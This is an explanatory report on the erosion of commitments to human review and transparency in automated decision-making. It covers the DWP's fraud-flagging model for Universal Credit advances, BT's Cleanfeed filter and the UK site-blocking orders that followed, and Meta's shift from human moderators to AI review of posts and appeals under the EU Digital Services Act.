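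The department treats a result as "good" when a group's rate of flags and the share of those flags that are correct move in the same direction. It was therefore satisfied with the figures for couples and for people who had reported an illness, because both measures were lower for these groups. That reasoning is weak, because the software flagged couples almost as often as single people, but the flags were right less than a quarter as often. If 40 of every 100 flags on single people were right (an invented figure), fewer than ten of every 100 on couples would be. This looks like the error in the worked example, but it passes the department's test.

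The department said it could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act, which was age. It takes most of its data on the others from an optional questionnaire and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, but too few of the flagged claimants had done so. It also tested nationality, which it said is not a protected characteristic, although the Act defines race to include nationality.

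Testing has narrowed in at least one respect. The early tests included gender and pregnancy, but neither appears in the 2025 results, even though Schofield had written that the department was using three protected characteristics and adding more. Poor data leaves the department unable to show that the software treats men and women alike, though it may also be a good reason to distrust the early tests. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

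The department concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the software, which it promised to retrain. Its reasons included the short delays and, "crucially", that a human always reviews the evidence. The department thus used its promise of human review to excuse what it had found when gathering the promised evidence of fairness, although a caseworker's correct decision does not help the honest people whom the software should not have flagged.

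Its other main argument is that the software is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. Most flags could still be wrong. For example, if 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be, and the other 94% would be honest. The department has not published the real percentages alongside its ratio.

The savings are also modest. The software directly saved less than £5 million in three years, according to a letter from Schofield summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). The department estimates that yearly fraud on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to at most £60 million in 2024–25, but Schofield credited most of the improvement to the department's controls as a whole. The department told auditors that it could not separate the software's cost from its other spending on data analysis.

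### Housing benefit and Universal Credit reviews

The department also uses software to choose existing claims for review. Its Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and flags some of them, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*.

A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, covers people who already receive Universal Credit. Until recently it chose cases at random or with simple rules rather than machine learning. An agent asks the claimant for evidence and interviews them by phone. Claimants have two weeks to respond, and the department can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

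The National Audit Office reports that these reviews found an incorrect claim in 32% of cases in 2022–23, 24% in 2023–24 and 20% in 2024–25. Each figure was lower than the department expected. Staff and contractors reviewed 924,000 cases in 2024–25, so roughly 740,000 reviews found nothing wrong.

A random sample that the department checked for its fraud statistics found errors in a higher share of cases, 24%. This shows that being selected for review was poor evidence that a person had done anything wrong. It does not prove that the selection rules were worse than chance, because the random exercise counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviews looked for larger sums.

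In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department repeated its first assurance, that staff would make all the decisions. Four in five reviews currently find nothing, so better selection could spare many people a pointless review. The model could also concentrate the pointless reviews on particular groups, which only a breakdown of the results by group would show.

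The department had been developing three other models since 2022–23, to find undeclared savings, partners and income from self-employment. It expected to decide in 2025–26 whether to use them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal documents, reports that fairness analyses of pilot tools had already found disparities. The campaign group also says the department went to court to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret.

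### Disclosure up to late 2026

On 16 December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a record of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under a government-wide transparency standard. The record describes the human decision and the safeguards in much the same words as the fairness assessment. The department withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the software, what data it trained the software on and who it shares data with. It cited a freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper crime prevention.

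Someone refused information under that law can complain and have the refusal overturned. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the transparency standard has no such route, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before it left the European Union, visited the department and received classified information. It closed its inquiry in August 2026, satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

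This evidence is useful but does not explain why the software flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often. Software that never uses nationality can still treat nationalities differently if it uses something that varies between them, such as how long a person has lived at an address.

The department also wrote to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 about an assessment of the advances model's effectiveness (Department for Work and Pensions (2026)). Trendall had reported that this assessment would describe the promised retraining. The National Audit Office's yearly *Report on Accounts* (2026) has no section on machine learning, though the 2023 edition had one.

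MPs still struggle to get figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and what the rates were for each protected group. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood replied for the government that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Her answer is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review, but a reader who did not know about the model could easily conclude that the department had nothing like it.

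### Two new laws

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the department require banks to help it check whether claimants are eligible. The department can also demand information from more organisations during criminal investigations. The government expected these powers to save £1.5 billion by 2029–30.

The Act also provides for an independent reviewer of the bank checks. This role is set in law, so it is harder to drop than a promise in a letter to MPs, but it does not cover the fairness of the advances model.

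Britain had kept its own version of Article 22, the European restriction on solely automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more widely, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and give them access to a human who can intervene. Trendall describes the Act as strengthening citizens' rights, which is a fair description of these safeguards. But they mostly help people after an automated decision has been made, so the department's promise that a person will always decide first now depends more on its own policy.

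The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The new safeguards probably won't help someone whose advance the software flags, because a caseworker decides whether to pay. The safeguards would apply only if a court or regulator accepted that pausing the payment was itself a significant decision.

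## British web blocking: a filter for child abuse images put to other uses

In 2004 BT, one of the largest internet service providers (ISPs), introduced Britain's first large web filter, called Cleanfeed, to stop customers from opening images of child sexual abuse. People decided which pages were illegal, and software then blocked them. BT said it could not extend the filter to anything else, but in 2011 the High Court ordered the company to use the same technology against a piracy site.

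### How Cleanfeed blocked a page

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that the internet industry set up in 1996 under government pressure, takes reports of child abuse images from the public. It can have pages on British servers removed, but most of the images are hosted abroad, so it also gives ISPs a list of URLs (full web addresses) to block. BT did not publish the design of its blocking system, but Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* pieces it together from several accounts.

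Every website has a numerical IP address, which it may share with many other sites. BT looked up the IP address of each site on the list and changed the routing in its network so that web requests for those addresses went to a proxy, an intermediate server. The proxy compared the full URL of each request with the list. If it found a match, it returned an error message. Otherwise it fetched the page.

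If one illegal picture were on a server that also hosted 200 harmless sites, blocking the server's IP address would cut off all of them. Cleanfeed would divert requests for all 200 sites to the proxy but block only the picture. This precision mattered because 87% of sites in a survey that Clayton cites shared an address with at least one other. The method was also cheap because the proxy handled only a small part of BT's traffic.

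Clayton found that customers could detect which addresses BT was diverting, and so work out which sites were on the secret list. He could not lawfully test most other weaknesses, because a successful test would have fetched illegal images. He also could not get permission to add a page of legal pictures to the list for testing.

### What BT, ministers and the IWF said

Civil liberties groups warned in 2004 that the technology could be used to censor other material. Pierre Danon, the head of BT's retail business, replied that BT could act because viewing child abuse images was itself a crime. "We do not intend to, nor can we, extend this to other areas", he said, according to Pinsent Masons' *BT to block access to child porn sites*. But BT did have the technical ability to extend the blocking, because the proxy could block any URL on its list.

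In a briefing to the industry, quoted by McIntyre (2011) in *Newzbin2*, BT said it "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to widen the blocking system became too great. It also thought copyright holders were unlikely to choose it as a defendant.

Ministers did not promise to limit the filter's use. *Blair Welcomes BT's Child Porn Filter* (MarkJ, 2004) reported that Tony Blair, then prime minister, welcomed the filter in July 2004. That November, a minister told the House of Lords that the government encouraged any measure to reduce the availability of abuse images (Hansard, 2004). In 2006 the government gave all consumer broadband providers until the end of 2007 to block the IWF's list. *Govt sets target for blocking child porn sites* (The Register, 2006) reported that the Home Office had also considered blocking websites that "glorified terrorism" and wanted the flexibility to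 change its policy.

The IWF's director, Peter Robbins, called its remit "paramount" (The Register, *IWF reforms could pave way for UK net censorship*, 2006). But the IWF controlled only its own list. Edwards (2006), in *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed*, warned that nothing prevented the state from having other sites blocked. In 2009 the government dropped its plan to legislate, after a survey found that blocking already covered more than 98% of home connections.

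### The people who assess the abuse list

IWF analysts are trained by the police and assess reported pages against the criminal law (McIntyre, 2018, *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom*). Clayton cites an early IWF figure that only 33% of reports to its hotline proved potentially illegal, which suggests that the analysts' review was more than nominal. Those reports came from the public, however, so the figure does not show how readily analysts would reject a machine's suggestions. Some site owners may also have shown the IWF harmless pictures while showing everyone else illegal ones.

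The best-known dispute began on 5 December 2008, when the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the band Scorpions, because of the album's cover picture. Shops had sold the album legally for decades. ISPs serving an estimated 95% of British home users blocked the article, according to Wikipedia's *Administrators' noticeboard/2008 IWF action*.

Because of the two-stage design, listing one article led ISPs to send all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies. Wikipedia could no longer tell these customers apart by IP address, and those without accounts could not edit any article. The IWF reviewed the case and removed the entry on 9 December, according to *Cleanfeed*, a page by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group.

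People had reviewed the picture before the block, but their judgement was disputed. Wikipedia had thousands of editors who noticed the side effects. The owner of a small site might never have found out about a block, because the IWF almost never notified sites before listing them, and many ISPs showed customers a fake error message. The IWF recommended that ISPs show an honest notice but did not require it.

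In 2014 Ken Macdonald audited the IWF's compliance with human rights. On his recommendation, the IWF created an appeal process open to anyone who thinks it has wrongly assessed a page. The IWF first reviews its own decision, then the police do, and finally an independent inspector, a retired High Court judge, can hear a formal appeal. McIntyre notes that nobody had used the process by the time of the 2017 inspection report. The analysts may have made few mistakes, but people may also have failed to appeal because they did not know a page was blocked.

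The analysts' workload appears to have grown. The IWF's published policy put the list at about 500 URLs in 2017. In May 2019 it held 5,800, which the IWF's chief executive called "pretty average", and it had at times reached 12,000, according to *Preventing access to indecent images of children* by IICSA, a public inquiry into child sexual abuse. One likely reason is that the IWF began searching the web itself in 2014, at the government's request, instead of waiting for reports.

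Automated tools now apply some of the decisions people have made about images. The IWF distributes a list of hashes, digital fingerprints calculated from known abuse images, and by 2018 the list had more than 200,000. Facebook, Google and other companies compare pictures with these hashes and can block copies automatically. Some of the hashes come from a police database, so the IWF did not make all the original decisions.

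Under this system a person needs to classify a picture only once, which gives analysts more time for new material. But nobody has to look at an individual match before software blocks an upload. A Microsoft researcher estimated that the company's matching software, which also recognises altered copies, would be wrong about once in two billion images. That estimate excludes mistakes in the original classification, which the software would repeat for every copy.

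### Using the list to report people to the police

BT designed Cleanfeed so that police could not use it to identify customers who tried to open a blocked page. But from 2006, with the IWF's permission and under Home Office supervision, the South West Grid for Learning ran a pilot in 2,500 schools that automatically reported attempts to open pages on the IWF's list to the police.

In ten years the system produced 12 reports, McIntyre writes. Two were false alarms, one led to a criminal charge and one to a caution. The system later went on sale to other schools as a device that also checks against a police list of terrorist material.

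This widened the scope of blocking, but the IWF was stricter about what could go on its own list. It excluded illegal drawings and other non-photographic images, partly because it feared losing public support for blocking. By mid-2017 it had also given up its responsibilities for adult obscenity and hate speech.

### The Newzbin2 judgment

Newzbin charged its users for help finding pirated films and other files. Film studios won a copyright case against it in 2010, and it soon closed. A nearly identical site, Newzbin2, then opened under unknown operators outside the court's reach, so the studios asked the High Court to make BT block it.

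They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which lets the court issue an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright. Regulations implementing a European directive had added the section in 2003, the year before Cleanfeed began, so BT's promise to limit the filter could never have prevented a court from ordering otherwise.

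Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. Meale (2011), in *NewzBin2*, sets out BT's objections and his answers.

| BT's objection | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Customers used Newzbin2 to infringe copyright, not BT's service | European case law also treats companies that only provide internet access as intermediaries |
| BT did not know of particular infringements by particular people | BT knew that its customers were using the site to infringe on a large scale |
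| European law protects companies that merely carry data | It protects them from liability but still allows injunctions |
| Blocking would amount to general monitoring | The order did not require BT to monitor all its customers' data |
| The law did not provide for this limit on free expression | Such an order was a foreseeable use of section 97A |
| The studios had an interest in only 70% of the content | The block would also benefit other copyright owners |
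| Many more requests would follow | The expense would lead copyright owners to concentrate on the worst sites |
| Users could get round the block | It would be justified even if it stopped only a minority |

Cleanfeed weakened BT's defence. Arnold wrote that the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution", and that BT had not called the cost excessive. A film industry representative said the studios chose BT partly because it already had the technology. McIntyre argues that without Cleanfeed, BT could have said that its obligations were unclear. By 2011 it was also unrealistic to think that BT could simply cancel Cleanfeed.

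Clayton pointed out on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that Cleanfeed inspected only unencrypted web traffic, so customers might get round it by typing "https" instead of "http" to reach the encrypted version of the site.

### Erosion or lawful extension?

The order expanded the filter to a use that BT had ruled out at launch, but BT did not choose this expansion. It had refused to block the site without a court order and had opposed the studios in court. Pinsent Masons reported that BT afterwards called the judgment "helpful" because copyright owners now had to "convince a judge".

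The new use also had safeguards that the abuse list lacked. The studios had to prove their case, and the judge answered BT's objections in a public ruling. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that the draft order let either side return to court if circumstances changed, including the block's cost or effectiveness. It is fairer to call the order a lawful extension than a secret breach, but it still showed that customers could not rely on BT's assurance.

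These safeguards work best when somebody argues against the block. The High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014) records that after Newzbin2, the ISPs stopped opposing copyright orders and negotiated only their wording. Judges granted most of the orders without a hearing, and neither side appealed. Open Rights Group's *Internet Regulation Part I* (2020) lists these injunctions as one of four areas of British law on removing online content that needed significant improvement.

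### From one site to hundreds

BT had warned the court that the case would be the "thin end of the wedge" and lead to hundreds of injunctions, Silicon UK reported. The number of blocked sites eventually reached the hundreds, although one injunction can cover many sites. The figures below come from the High Court's list of copyright orders, ISPreview (2017), TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* and ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026).

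| Date | Sites subject to blocking orders |
|---|---|
| October 2011 | 1 |
| October 2014 | 41, for copyright alone |
| March 2017 | More than 100 (3,814 URLs at one ISP) |
| July 2019 | Well over 100 |
| May 2026 | Hundreds, or thousands including copies and proxies |

Cost slowed the growth of blocking, as Arnold had expected. An unopposed application cost copyright owners about £14,000 per site, and updating a block cost another £3,600 a year. TorrentFreak suggested that the expense partly explained a pause in new requests in 2019.

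The *Cartier* case extended blocking to trade marks. The owner of Cartier and Montblanc wanted the five main ISPs to block six websites that sold counterfeit goods. Section 97A covers only copyright, and trade mark law had no equivalent, but Arnold granted the orders under the court's general power to issue injunctions.

His judgment also shows that ISPs did not have to reuse the abuse filter. BT first used Cleanfeed to carry out copyright orders and later added a second system, Nominum. Virgin adapted its abuse filter, but Sky spent a six-figure sum on a separate system for court orders, and TalkTalk also kept the two systems separate. Separate equipment makes it easier to keep a filter to its original purpose, but ISPs can still block sites by other means.

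### The family filters

In July 2013 David Cameron, then prime minister, announced that BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin would offer new customers filters for material unsuitable for children. The filters cover broad categories such as pornography, gambling and social networking. None runs on Cleanfeed, though BT uses Nominum both for its family filter and to block sites under court orders.

Households can refuse family filters, and most did. By mid-2014, only 4.3% of new Virgin customers and 36% of new TalkTalk customers had turned one on. People on public wifi have less choice, because the main providers, with over 90% of that market, agreed to filter all their users' connections. Like the blocking of abuse images, these filters came from voluntary agreements made under the threat of regulation, but they cover much legal material, which ISPs can miscategorise.

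### Blocking without a new application

The early copyright orders let copyright owners tell ISPs about new addresses for a blocked site without going back to court. The film studios hired a company to check the sites' locations every hour. The company also told ISPs when a legitimate site had started sharing a blocked address, so that they could lift the block.

Newer orders leave more of the decision to the applicant. In October 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk won a court order requiring ISPs to block four sites in a case over counterfeit medicines. It later won an order that lets it certify further sites itself, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *UK court weighs in to stop counterfeit pharmaceuticals with dynamic website blocking*. The broadcaster Sky has an injunction that lets it have sites and servers blocked in real time, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory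 (2025).

An order reported in May 2026 goes further for film and television piracy. It lets six studios and streaming companies have any service that meets set criteria blocked without applying to the court for each site. They want this because pirates can now register new addresses faster than a court can hear applications. The order was due to expire after six months, around November, unless the court extended it, and the companies must report to the court on how it has worked.

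These reports preserve some supervision, but a judge no longer examines each site before customers lose access to it. This weakens review more clearly than Newzbin2 did, because BT had been reassured by the need to convince a judge. ISPreview noted that the ruling was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how it guarded against accidental blocking.

Parliament has also created a blocking power that does not depend on copyright or trade marks. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023 according to Freedom House, lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order ISPs to restrict access to a service that breaks its duties under the Act. Ofcom can do this if lesser measures, such as cutting off the service's payments or advertising, would not be enough, and a judge must agree before any block begins.

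## Meta: human appeals and public data about automated moderation

The newest British blocking orders let companies add sites without a judge examining each one. Social media companies have always removed posts without a judge's review, under rules they write themselves, and most users can appeal only to the company that removed the post. In 2018, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, promised that a person would review those appeals. It also ran CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread.

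By the end of 2020, Meta had acknowledged that not every appeal would get human review, and in 2024 it closed CrowdTangle. European Union law now requires that humans be involved in appeals and that researchers have access to data.

### How software moderates posts

The simplest method is to block copies of known items by their hashes, as companies do with the IWF's list. For new material, a company needs a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score passes a high threshold, the software removes the post automatically. Posts with middling scores go to a queue for human review, as may posts that users report. Users whose posts are removed can then appeal.

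The choice of threshold matters a great deal at this scale. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people publish a billion posts a day and one in a thousand breaks the rules.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Harmful posts missed | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 53% | 12% |

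At the lower threshold, the software leaves 99.9% of harmless posts alone, but more than half of the posts it removes are harmless because harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones. Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. If one in ten of the people whose harmless posts are removed appeals, reviewers get about 100,000 justified appeals a day, and the other 900,000 posts stay down. Reviewing those appeals at two minutes each would keep more than 400 people busy full time, not counting appeals from people who did break the rules.

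Meta's own estimate of its errors is also high. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

### The promise of 2018 and the loss of reviewers in 2020

Until 2018, Facebook let people appeal the removal of a profile, page or group, but not of a single post. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018), a company vice president, announced appeals for posts removed as nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Each appeal would be reviewed by Facebook's team, "always by a person", typically within 24 hours. Facebook was also working to let people add context that might change the decision. The company then had more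 than 7,500 content reviewers. Bickert blamed most of their mistakes on human fallibility, and a second person's review was meant to correct them.

That July, Facebook described the new appeals to a committee of the US House of Representatives (2018) and said it continually audited its reviewers' accuracy. But the promise of a human reviewer was only a public statement that no outsider could enforce. Facebook began publishing figures on appeals in 2019, but they did not show how many appeals a person had reviewed, so there is no good baseline for the early period.

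In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Facebook sent its contract reviewers home. Many could not do their work from home, partly because it involved private and disturbing material. The company relied more on software and kept the remaining reviewers for the most dangerous content. Users could still tell Facebook that they disagreed with a removal, but it could not always offer them an appeal.

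The company attributed this to a temporary shortage of staff. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company also said, more generally, that not all appeals would receive human review. So the 2018 promise no longer held for at least some users.

### The breast cancer decision

Facebook set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, to hear appeals against its content decisions. One of the board's first cases concerned a user in Brazil who posted pictures of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram in October 2020, for a national awareness campaign. Five of the eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, which Facebook's rules allowed for that purpose. A nudity classifier removed the post because it failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" on the image.

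The user appealed to Facebook, but the company noticed its mistake only after the case reached the Board. It restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended. It then asked the Board to drop the case, since both sides now agreed the post should stay up. The Board refused. If Facebook could end a case by correcting its mistake, the Board would become part of the company's internal process and lose its independence.

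Facebook also argued that the Board should judge the outcome and ignore whether software or a person had reached it. A user may well care only about getting the post back. But here the method explained the outcome, and in its ruling of 28 January 2021 the Board criticised the lack of proper human oversight. It accepted that Facebook needed software to find possible violations, and that abuse images may need instant removal. It recommended that the company:

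- tell users when software has removed their post
- let them appeal to a person when software finds that a post breaks the nudity rules
- audit a representative sample of automated removals

Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) describes such recommendations as non-binding. In its reply to the Board's first set, Facebook (2021) rejected one on COVID-19 misinformation and was still assessing whether five others were feasible. Engadget reported that Facebook agreed to test telling people when software had removed their posts, but did not commit to doing so permanently. On the right to a human reviewer, Facebook promised only to keep assessing the balance between manual and automated review.

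Meta did improve the classifier. It explained that the software had few examples to learn from because breast cancer posts were rare among the nudity on Instagram. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes the changes. The Board has reported that, over 30 days in early 2023, the changes sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. That is a real gain in human review before removal, though it covers one narrow subject.

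According to the Oversight Board's table tracking its recommendations, Meta reported that it was telling users about automated removals but had not published information to demonstrate this. In a later case about breast self-examination, the Board repeated its advice on detection and auditing.

### Fewer removals from January 2025

Human review is expensive because Meta receives so many appeals. In February 2024 alone, according to the Board, it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. By then, people could choose a reason for their appeal from a menu, such as that the post was a joke or was meant to raise awareness, and about 80% did.

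On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and said its automated scans would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. The company would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations, and would require more confidence that a post broke its rules before removing it. Kaplan acknowledged that appeals could be frustratingly slow and said Meta was adding staff to handle them.

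Meta later reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and that bullying and violent content on Facebook rose slightly. This is the trade-off in the table above, where a higher threshold prevents many wrongful removals but misses more harmful posts. The figures are not evidence that Meta got better at judging appeals.

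### AI models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators, such as those at Accenture, and more on tools built on large language models (Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026)). Social Media Today reported that Meta would deploy the new systems once it had "seen them consistently perform better" than its existing methods. Meta named no outside body to check whether the systems met that condition.

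The same announcement shows how far the company's assurance about appeals had narrowed.

| Date | The company's position on human review of appeals |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | A person reviews every appeal against the removal of a post in the categories covered |
| 2020 | Not all appeals will receive human review |
| February 2021 | The company will keep assessing the balance between people and software |
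| March 2026 | People keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts |

The last of these commitments, quoted in Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, does not mention appeals over individual posts, which were the subject of the 2018 promise.

By June, Meta was using AI for half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline incorrectly applies the 90% figure to staff instead of workload. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes Meta as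 rerouting requests for human review to language models, but it is unclear whether these include users' appeals.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told The Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". Some teams had half or two thirds of their former staff. The employees said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that wrongful removals had become harder for users to reverse.

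Meta denied that moderation was failing. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also said users could still appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 800 mistakes on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages, and an AI system makes 570 and 300. The AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in other languages. Outsiders would need Meta's results for each language to tell whether this is happening.

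A lower error rate on first decisions also doesn't show that AI should decide appeals. An appeal is most useful when the second reviewer is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. A classifier that cannot read the Portuguese for "breast cancer" will probably fail on the same picture again. Two different models might catch more of each other's errors, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. A tired human reviewer may do no better, which is another reason for Meta to publish separate reversal rates for people and software.

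### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle began as a start-up whose software showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts were getting. Facebook bought it in November 2016 and offered it free to newsrooms and, later, to academic researchers. Users could quickly see what was spreading, including material moderators had missed, but CrowdTangle did not list removed posts.

The data sometimes embarrassed the company. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a journalist at The New York Times, began using CrowdTangle to publish daily lists of the links with the most engagement on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected that engagement does not measure how many people see a post. The objection was fair, but only Facebook had the viewing figures. In August 2021 it began publishing a quarterly report on widely viewed content, using measures it chose itself.

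By then Meta had broken up the CrowdTangle team. Brandon Silverman, the tool's co-founder, left later that year, and in January 2022 the company stopped accepting new users. Meta closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Outsiders had used CrowdTangle for years, so the company weakened this commitment before withdrawing it.

The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, lets researchers see how often people viewed a post and search comments, which CrowdTangle did not allow. But access is narrower. Applicants apply through a research centre at the University of Michigan and must belong to an academic or non-profit institution, which excludes most commercial newsrooms. Researchers do much of the detailed analysis in a secure environment that limits what they can take out. These restrictions help protect users' privacy but make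 it harder for reporters to check Meta's claims on the day it makes them.

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires versions of both commitments. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook and Instagram each have about 259 million, according to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms.

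When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. The platform also sends these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The user can complain free of charge for at least six months. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

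This rule comes close to the 2018 promise, but it has the weakness Green found in similar laws, since a platform could have a person approve a language model's answers without checking them. It also protects only users in the EU.

Anyone still dissatisfied can take the case to a certified dispute body, usually at little or no cost. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision.

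The law firm Slaughter and May explains that researchers who meet certain conditions have a right to data on a platform's public interface, such as the number of likes or comments on a post. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to seek some non-public data, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. Such data could eventually reveal more about moderation than CrowdTangle did.

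### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission opened proceedings on 30 April 2024. One of its concerns was that Meta was closing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement shortly before the European Parliament elections. Meta set up live displays for the June elections but still closed CrowdTangle in August.

In October 2025, the European Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta on appeals, the reporting of illegal content and researchers' access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It found that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

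The Commission complained that users who appealed could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. Facebook had said in 2018 that it was working to let people add context, and the Commission evidently did not find a menu of reasons sufficient. In its published findings, the Commission did not address whether people or software decided the appeals.

Meta denied breaking the law. It said it had changed its reporting, appeals and data tools since the DSA took effect, and was confident that they met the requirements. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that Meta kept negotiating instead of fighting the case.

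The negotiations ended on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20. Meta will also remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting. An easier form matters more now that Meta depends on users to report lesser violations.

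The rest of the case was still open in early December 2026:

- The findings on researchers' access remain unresolved.
- The Commission is still investigating the lack of a real-time election-monitoring tool and the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).
- In July it reached preliminary findings on addictive design (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)).
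- On 3 December it added findings on scam advertisements (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

Preliminary findings are not final, and Meta can still answer them or offer further commitments.

### An appeal board and a regulator

| | Oversight Board | DSA dispute bodies | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Created by the company, which funds it through a trust | Private bodies that national regulators certify | Regulator under EU law |
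| What it examines | Selected posts and the policies behind them | Single decisions that users bring | A platform's whole system |
| Power over Meta | Binding on the post under the company's own charter, but advisory on policy | Advisory | Binding |
| Fine for a breach | None | None | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Meta gave the Board's trust $130 million at the start, so the Board's members do not have to negotiate their budget every year. The Board has criticised Meta openly and asked it for the appeal to a person that it had promised in 2018. But by the end of 2021 the Board had published only 20 decisions, while users had submitted more than a million cases. Because the Board picks significant or difficult cases, the share of Meta's decisions that it overturns cannot show how often Meta is wrong.

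The dispute bodies take cases from anyone eligible, but their figures have a similar weakness. According to the Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. People who go to a second appeal probably have stronger cases than most. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, can also rule for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed post. A default ruling does not show that the removal was wrong. Even so, Meta and TikTok could have corrected these decisions earlier, through their own appeals.

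Unlike the Board and the dispute bodies, the Commission can fine companies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and gave the company 90 working days to remedy that breach. The Commission had not fined Meta under the DSA by late July 2026, and the November settlement spared Meta a fine over reporting and appeals.

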